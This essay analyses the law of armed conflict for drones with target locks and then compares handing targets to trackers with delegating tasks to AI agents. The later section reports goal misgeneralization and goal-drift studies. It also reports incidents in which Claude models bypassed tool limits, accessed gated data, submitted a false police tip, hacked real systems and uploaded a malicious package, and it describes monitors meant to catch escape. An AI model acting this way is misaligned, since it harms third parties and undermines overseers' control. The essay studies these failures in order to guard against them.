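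The Protocol does not list the steps of verification. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, derives four from the Protocol's drafting history and from military manuals. Attackers have to gather information about the object, assess how reliable that information is, decide the object's legal status, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they checked. The crew has one report, an hour old, which would make the van a military objective if it was correct and is still current. The last step is the weakest because the pilot cannot yet tell whether this is the van in the report. After the handoff, the tracker has to stay on the van the pilot confirmed for that confirmation to remain valid.

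Attackers must do everything "feasible", which many governments define as whatever is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. For Sari, these considerations include the risk to troops who would have to collect more information, competing demands on reconnaissance, and the availability of weapons. An infantryman under fire may be unable to take a second look. A drone pilot who flies closer mainly risks a machine that costs a few hundred dollars, so the law can require more of the pilot. But flying closer may also cause the pilot to lose the chance to attack, which is a legitimate military consideration.

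The duty concerns what attackers do, so they can fulfil it and still misidentify the target. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, governments rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective.

### How sure the pilot has to be

Sari's survey of military manuals shows that states differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, attackers should seek more information even when doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic in war.

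If the crew thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this is the van with the shells, the Norwegian standard allows the attack and the French and Spanish ones almost certainly do not. The British standard also seems to rule it out, because the pilot would have to argue that a 40 percent chance of being wrong is not a substantial doubt. The manuals don't use percentages, and a crew can rarely estimate one reliably from a blurred image, but the comparison shows that two allied pilots looking at the same image could have different legal duties.

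Sari prefers a standard that requires an attacker to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm, and allows less certainty when the military advantage is greater. This is sensible in principle, but the crew estimates both the harm and the advantage, and a crew that wants to attack can easily overrate the advantage and underrate the harm.

A target box from recognition software would not help the operator much here, because many boxes may be wrong where military vehicles are rare, and automation bias makes these errors easy to miss.

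### Who has to check

The Protocol places the verification duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When governments negotiated it, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior officers could carry out such duties. Most states have since taken a wider view, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. According to Sari, the British manual applies the duty to anyone with any discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, also includes people who carry out attacks.

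An FPV pilot searching a road for trucks bears the whole duty to verify the target, because nobody else has looked at it. If a headquarters has chosen a van and sent its position, the planners are responsible for the quality of the reconnaissance report, and the pilot is responsible for confirming that the van is the one the report describes.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who bombs a position through bad weather without ever seeing it, relying on the aircraft's computers and a planning staff with its own lawyer. Jensen is right that armies routinely attack this way, but a drone pilot can usually see an image of the target, and so has information that the planners lacked. Jensen also quotes the Tallinn Manual, an expert text on cyber operations, under which anyone involved in an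 attack is expected to act if they learn that the target may be protected. A drone pilot who sees a sign that civilians may be present, such as a child's bicycle strapped to a targeted van, therefore cannot leave the matter to headquarters.

Danish and Norwegian guidance requires attackers to keep reassessing a target on an approved list until they attack it. For attacks on people, the Norwegian manual also requires attackers to identify the person again after losing sight of them. Applied to a tracker, that rule would require the pilot to confirm that the lock is still on the same person after the target passes behind trees. Nobody can do this if the link has already been lost.

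### Wait, look again or hold fire

A failing link gives the pilot a reason to decide quickly, but it isn't evidence of what the van is. The pilot can fly closer, stay outside the jamming and watch where the van goes, or ask the reconnaissance crew whether they followed it from the loading site. If one of these steps would probably show what the van is without losing the target, it is feasible and the pilot has to try it. If none is possible, the pilot has done what the verification duty requires but still doesn't know what the van is. The presumption of civilian status then applies, and the pilot has to hold fire.

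The crew should finish verifying the target before the handoff and use the time afterwards to watch for changes. If they lock on first and finish checking during the dive, they depend on the link holding. If it fails partway, the drone completes an attack that nobody has verified, even though the pilot knew from the falling signal that the link was likely to fail.

Article 41 also protects anyone in or around the van whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as being out of combat. If soldiers climb out with their hands up while the pilot still has a picture, the pilot must turn the drone away. A white flag is more ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, but Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. If the soldiers surrender after the link fails, nobody is in a position to recognise it, and the attack,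 like a bullet already fired, cannot be stopped.

The organisation warns that using weapons that select people as targets and cannot recognise surrender may amount to a refusal to take prisoners, especially in swarms. This argument is much weaker when the weapon is locked onto one soldier whom a pilot has just examined. It would be stronger if a unit locked onto soldiers from so far away that it could never see them surrender.

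### When nobody can cancel the attack

Suppose the crew did everything right, locked on and then lost the link. Ten seconds before impact, a reconnaissance drone shows that the van is full of furniture and that a family is getting in. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but without the link they can't do either. Lawyers could resolve this conflict in three ways.

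On a strict reading, the attackers have broken the rule. Its text does not include the word "feasible", which qualifies the verification duty. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the laws of war, writes that attackers cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Sari cites a stronger claim by the philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh, that precautions are "inherently reliant on continuous human judgement". If so, a crew that gives up the ability to respond has given up something the law requires. But the strict reading would also mean that an artillery crew broke the law whenever a civilian walked up to the target after they fired, and states have never treated artillery that way.

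The opposite reading is that the rule no longer applies once cancellation is impossible. The customary version requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel, and the ICRC describes the duty in the same terms, but nothing is feasible after the link fails. Sari's view that the duty to verify ends when the engagement begins also fits this reading. But taken alone, this reading would reward an army for buying weapons without a link, because it would then escape the duty to cancel.

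A middle view is that attackers who will be unable to cancel must check more before the handoff. The ICRC takes this approach to autonomous weapons, holding that whoever activates one must allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before it strikes. The Swiss jurist Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, also accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, provided that they set the weapon's parameters and give it the information it needs. For the van, the pilot would have to consider everyone who could reach it before impact as well as everyone already beside it. The ICRC adds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions by themselves, so it would probably not accept early checks as a reason to remove a link that could have stayed.

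Sari disputes the ICRC's approach for weapons that select their own targets. He argues that when somebody activates such a weapon, there is no particular object to verify yet, so nobody can complete the duty to verify. He also thinks software may carry out parts of the duty if it does them well enough, whereas the ICRC reserves legal judgements for people. This dispute matters less for a target lock because the pilot can see the van on the screen, and both sides would want the pilot to verify it before handing over control.

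The view that attackers must check more beforehand is the most convincing of the three. It demands nothing impossible after the link fails, and it requires the pilot to consider the likely failure when deciding whether to lock on. It doesn't specify how long an early check remains valid. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) treated that as an open question for autonomous weapons, according to Sari. The answer has to depend on the place. With the invented rates used earlier, the chance that nobody new arrives within 15 seconds is 99 percent on the country track and 61 percent on the town street, so a check made 15 seconds beforehand could be adequate on the track but not on the street.

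While the link works, the duty to cancel applies in full, though there may be too little time to do so, as at Grdelica. But a pilot with a good link who fails to notice a family at the target because they are watching a second drone cannot argue that cancelling was impossible. The commander who assigned the pilot both drones may share the blame.

### Choosing a weapon that keeps its link

A unit often has both fibre-optic drones and drones with a target lock in the same shelter. When it chooses between them, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

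The ICRC argues that the rules may require an attacker to use another weapon instead of an autonomous one if the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce harm to civilians. Using an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The ICRC makes this argument only about autonomous weapons, but the article is not limited to them, and the reasoning applies equally well to a target lock.

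Jensen argues instead that the Protocol prescribes an analysis that either a person or a machine may perform. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's senior lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". On this view, a commander should choose the weapon that will harm fewer civilians, whether a person or a machine steers it at the end. Sari takes a position between the two, arguing that people must do the checking where they can do it with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal, but not where their involvement would slow an attack so much that it no longer served its purpose.

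All three would probably agree about the van. On the country track, a fibre-optic drone offers little extra protection during a 15-second dive, so a commander could reasonably save it for a heavily jammed target. In the town, its pilot could respond to most of the people who appear during the dive, so a commander who had one ready would need a good reason to send the other kind. One good reason would be that the van is 60 kilometres away. The price difference, perhaps several hundred dollars, is a poor reason for a single attack. Scarcity is a better one, because a unit that uses its last fibre-optic drone on this van won't have it for the next.

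The lack of a connected weapon that can reach the van does not automatically permit the attacker to use whichever weapons are left. The attacker can also wait for the van to leave the town, attack another target of similar value, or give up the attack.

### When the lock jumps and kills civilians

Suppose a pilot properly verifies that a van is the intended target and locks on. The link then fails, the tracker switches to a similar van, and the strike kills four members of a family. The legal consequences depend heavily on what each person involved in the strike knew about the tracker.

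The pilot has probably committed no crime. The Protocol makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and this pilot aimed at something else. International judges assess such decisions on the information available at the time. Sari notes that in the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the test was whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. The pilot needs some evidence for that belief. In the case over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence argued without success that enemy forces might have been there, because the judges found no credible intelligence to support the claim. A saved reconnaissance report and the picture from the moment of designation could greatly help an honest pilot show that the belief was reasonable.

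The pilot's legal position changes if they had seen locks jump in traffic before and still locked on in a busy street. In the 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, ICTY judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires more. Under its statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A pilot who knows of a 5 percent risk of a jump might be reckless, but does not know that one will occur. The same conduct could therefore be a crime under the ICTY's test but not under the ICC's. Operators who pick out civilians on purpose, as the UN commission found they had around Kherson, meet both tests.

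Commanders see more attacks than any one pilot. Imagine a unit that makes 200 attacks with target locks in a month, each with an invented 2 percent chance that the lock ends up on another vehicle. The unit should expect four such strikes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

A jump is unlikely for any one pilot, but the commander who ordered all 200 attacks can be nearly certain that at least one will occur. It is unsettled whether a court would add the attacks together in this way, since prosecutors normally have to prove a crime in a particular attack. But a commander who has these figures can hardly claim that the fourth wrong strike was unforeseeable.

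A known failure rate also changes what the commander must do before each attack. The ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable civilian harm when it weighs an attack, and that ought to include harm from a jump. With a 5 percent chance of hitting a neighbouring car with four people in it, the expected toll is 0.2 deaths, on top of any harm around the intended target. If the rate is high and most of the surrounding vehicles are civilian, the attack may also be indiscriminate, because the unit cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective there. The ICRC similarly holds that users of ordinary guided munitions, which it does not regard as autonomous, have to understand how the guidance works and what could disturb it in order to judge whether an attack is lawful.

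An army might then prefer not to count its wrong strikes. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defence. But this liability applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every pilot made an honest mistake, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, which is much harder.

Jensen argues that there is no accountability gap, because the duty to take precautions extends to commanders at every level and to the people who develop, review and approve a weapon. This shows that many people owe a duty, but not that any of them is liable, since each may have known only some of the facts and none may have had criminal intent. Jensen is more persuasive when he takes up the legal scholar Laura Dickinson's case for administrative accountability. Inquiries, individual sanctions and changes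 to procedure do not require proof of intent, and they could lead an army to withdraw a faulty tracker. But they can also end with little consequence for anyone, as happened after the 2021 Kabul strike.

The state is liable separately under Article 91 of the Protocol, which makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A victim's family need not prove that anybody meant to kill, but there must still be a violation. If the crew took every feasible precaution and the jump was unexpected, the state can argue that it broke no rule, and the family may receive only what the state chooses to give. If the army knew that its tracker confused similar vans and told nobody, the family's case is far stronger, because warning the crews would have been a feasible precaution.

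### What a weapons review should test

Article 36 requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, and must review it again after a modification that alters how it functions. Sari reports that states generally treat the sensors and computers a weapon needs as part of the weapon system, which would include a cheap guidance module. Adding a target lock to a drone changes how the drone functions, so it should trigger a review, as should a software update that changes what the drone does after losing its target.

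Besides counting hits, the review should record what the drone struck each time it missed, and whether the lock had drifted or jumped. Testers should put similar vehicles beside the target and trees in front of it, cut the link at different distances, and use a camera no better than those used in combat. They should check what the drone does when its target disappears, how often trained pilots notice a bad lock on the real display, and how late an abort command can arrive and still work.

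The number of trials matters too. If the true rate of wrong-object strikes is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if TFL-1's 10 hits in 10 trial launches were all on the intended target, a system with a true rate of 26 percent would still produce no wrong-object strikes in 10 trials about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 299 trials without a wrong-object strike. That many trials are affordable with a drone that can dive at a car, turn away and repeat the run, as the one in Janusz's test did, but far too expensive with a missile that destroys itself each time. Missile reviewers therefore have to rely more on simulation and on flights that carry only the seeker.

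The reviewers' findings should reach the pilots as limits on use. A module that almost never loses a lone truck in a field but often confuses vans in traffic could be lawful to use in the field but not in traffic. Knowing this gives a pilot a concrete reason to hold fire in traffic, which a pilot would lack after ten seconds of training that never mentioned the problem.

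## Handing a chosen objective to an autonomous AI agent

A pilot who locks onto a van has to allow for the tracker's mistakes beforehand, because there may be no chance to correct them later. People who give work to AI agents face a similar problem, because the agent pursues the objective they chose with little or no later correction. An agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, sometimes for hours unsupervised.

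### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. If a machine works so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in, he wrote, its users had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

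One of Norbert Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It can bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win on points.

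Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough. He compared its owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends no information about its position. A drone pilot has much the same problem when commands still get through but the video has frozen.

### Matching the parts

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent on Monday to resolve 214 customer complaints by Friday, because customers have been leaving. The parts of a lock-on attack correspond to parts of this task.

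| Guided weapon | AI agent | The complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Instruction | "Resolve the open complaints by Friday" |
| Pattern the tracker follows | Agent's working version of the goal | Get the number of open complaints to zero |
| Track drift | Goal drift | The agent puts less and less effort into each reply |
| Track swap | Pursuit of a look-alike goal | The agent closes complaints without solving them |
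| Lock indicator | Progress report | "180 of 214 closed" |
| Unsupervised interval | Time between human checks | Monday to Friday |

The count of open complaints falls whether the agent helps the customers or just closes their files. A progress report based on that count, like a steady track gate on the wrong truck, correctly shows what the software is doing but not whether that is what the person wanted.

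### Goals that looked right in training

The first experiments on competent pursuit of a wrong goal used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks by rewarding them for success. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

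Throughout training, "go right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin", and it was probably easier to learn. The researchers called the result goal misgeneralization, a term they took from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. It means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this was an error depends on what the researchers had meant, because the training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. When a pilot clicks on a soldier standing in a tank's hatch, the click is similarly ambiguous, because the tracker could follow either the soldier or the tank.

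In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

The case of these agents resembles one in which a pilot's tracking box includes both a parked truck and the wall behind it. Following the wall works as well as following the truck until the truck drives away. This is a closer match than a track swap, because the agents did not switch goals partway through.

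The difference between losing a target and swapping it applies better to AI agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with incompetence in new conditions. Teaching an agent to predict the effects of its actions more accurately would probably reduce incompetence, but could make a wrong goal more harmful because the agent would plan for it more skilfully. Similarly, better steering helps a drone hit the second truck after a swap.

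In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. With a real task, somebody first has to work out which other goal would look the same as the intended one during training.

### Drift during a long task

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, so it doesn't have to guess from rewards whether the coin matters, but it may still fail to keep to that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four agents the role of portfolio manager at an invented investment firm. Two used Anthropic's Claude models and two used OpenAI's GPT models. Each agent got a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then traded shares for 30 simulated quarters. During that time it received news articles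 and investor emails containing arguments for putting profit first instead, but no orders to change its goal.

The researchers measured how far the agent's spending moved away from the goal:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure

If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission companies in a calm run and 60 percent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. Any result below zero counted as zero. The researchers averaged 20 runs for each agent and condition.

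When the prompt only stated the goal, average drift was between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Because agents drifted from both goals, an existing preference for one of them doesn't fully explain the drift. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

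The emphatic prompt worked less well when the agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, and in 240 runs it never invested a smaller share in low-emission companies than it had in the calm runs. Overall, the agents drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, so a supervisor who reviewed only their purchases would have missed much of the drift.

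Arike and colleagues also investigated what caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length reduced drift greatly in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A tracker that updates its template has a similar weakness.

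The experiment is useful for showing how drift can happen, but not for estimating how often it happens now. All four models date from 2024, and current agents handle much longer tasks. The researchers advised against using the test to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best agent. Few real jobs involve such a stark choice between two goals or such persistent lobbying.

At the end of the harder runs, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. The answers generally matched the measured drift, which is more encouraging than anything in the evidence on lock indicators. A manager can therefore learn something by asking an agent what its goal is, as well as how far it has got. But the experiment concerned unintentional drift, and an agent hiding its goal might not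 answer honestly.

### Working around a restriction

An agent can also keep to its task while ignoring the limits on how to do it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and accessed data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

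Most of these cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not state how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts staff reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. The report is good evidence that agents do this, but it doesn't show how often.

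Persistence differs from a track swap in that the agent keeps the object its user chose but loses the conditions on it. An agent that avoids a fee may still fetch exactly the data its user asked for, much as a drone with a perfect lock hits the right truck after a family has walked up to it. With either persistence or a track swap, the agent's progress report would probably look fine, and its answer to "what is your goal?" might too.

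One of the form submissions shows how vague an instruction can be. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The people who set up the test had specified only a type of task and a very large range of webpages, leaving the website and the action open. This is closer to sending a missile to search a region than to marking a target. Wiener had warned that criticism of a machine may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". In this case, the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. According to Fortune, they learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

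### Evidence that the agent had but did not use

More serious cases came from tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

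This began as a human error, as if headquarters had told a pilot that an inhabited village was an empty firing range. A tracker could not have noticed the error, but Claude had evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret that evidence. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers install software.

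The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This was a hacking task with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off, so an agent answering complaints would presumably do this much less often.

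### Where the comparison fails

A tracker makes no plans and finishes its task within a minute or two. An agent may take thousands of different actions over a day, and can invent methods that the person who instructed it never considered. A pilot already has difficulty checking everything near the target before the handoff, and a person instructing an agent with a web browser has no comparable area to check.

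An agent also has to interpret its instruction, which can be an advantage. Wiener compared machines to the literal-minded magic in old stories, such as the enchanted broom that keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns the sorcerer's apprentice. A language model need not take its instructions so literally. If the agent can read the manager's emails about departing customers, it can work out that closing an unanswered complaint is useless. If one customer reports a smell of gas, it can recognise that the complaint shouldn't wait until Friday, even though the instruction did not mention gas.

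Some agents can therefore work out the reason for an instruction, which a tracker cannot do because a lock contains no information about why the target was chosen. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, such an agent could respond to the manager's reasons even when the manager is away. This difference is the biggest weakness of the comparison. But the hacking tests show that an agent with the relevant evidence may not use it well.

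An office agent can also check with its manager during a task, because it usually has a working connection, unlike a drone that has lost its radio link to the pilot. Waiting for an answer may only delay the task. The agent is left unsupervised mostly because the manager wants to do other work, not because the link is jammed.

The same abilities create a danger that a tracker doesn't pose, since a weapon whose lock has slipped will not try to prevent an abort. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. Working around a fee is far less serious, and the October cases do not show Claude resisting shutdown. But they show that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, and it could treat a stop button the same way. Wiener thought that no one could be both intelligent and completely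 obedient. He compared the problem to slavery, in which owners wanted their slaves to be both.

### Before and after the handoff

The comparison supports checking what the machine has understood before releasing it, as a Javelin gunner does by looking through the missile's own seeker. A manager can ask an agent to state its goal and limits before it starts. Asking about cases where the real goal and a similar one would lead to different actions should reveal more. "What will you do with a complaint you can't solve?" is a better test than asking the agent to repeat the instruction, for the same reason that moving the coin was a better test than leaving it by the wall. The agent may not do what it says, so the manager might also watch it handle a few difficult complaints first.

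Later checks also help, but their timing matters. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance per hour of slipping onto a wrong goal during 40 hours of work. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33 percent. If the manager looks only at the end, a slip leads to roughly 20 hours of wrong work on average. Checking every four hours reduces that to about two hours, assuming the checks always catch the slip. But even hourly checks would not prevent the agent from sending a false police tip in the first ten minutes. For actions that are hard to undo, such as submitting a form, paying money or deleting records, the agent should stop and get approval just before acting.

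The people who review an agent's work also need evidence other than its progress report. Anthropic found the hacking incidents by searching records of what its models had done. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic says it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. No human team could read that many, so the review relied on another AI system that could also make mistakes. The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance.

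The October report most directly supports the lesson of stopping when the object is lost. An agent that cannot finish a task within its limits is like a tracker whose truck has gone behind trees, and working around those limits is like widening the search until something matches. An agent can usually stop more safely than a weapon, which still has to come down somewhere with its explosives aboard, although a half-finished transfer of a company's records could also do damage.

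As with a swapped lock, a rule to stop when something goes wrong doesn't help if the software fails to detect the problem. A separate monitor can help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that in October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour.

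A monitor that stops too many harmless tasks has the same drawback as a tracker that keeps reporting a visible truck as lost. Users will be tempted to turn it off or approve every request without reading it.
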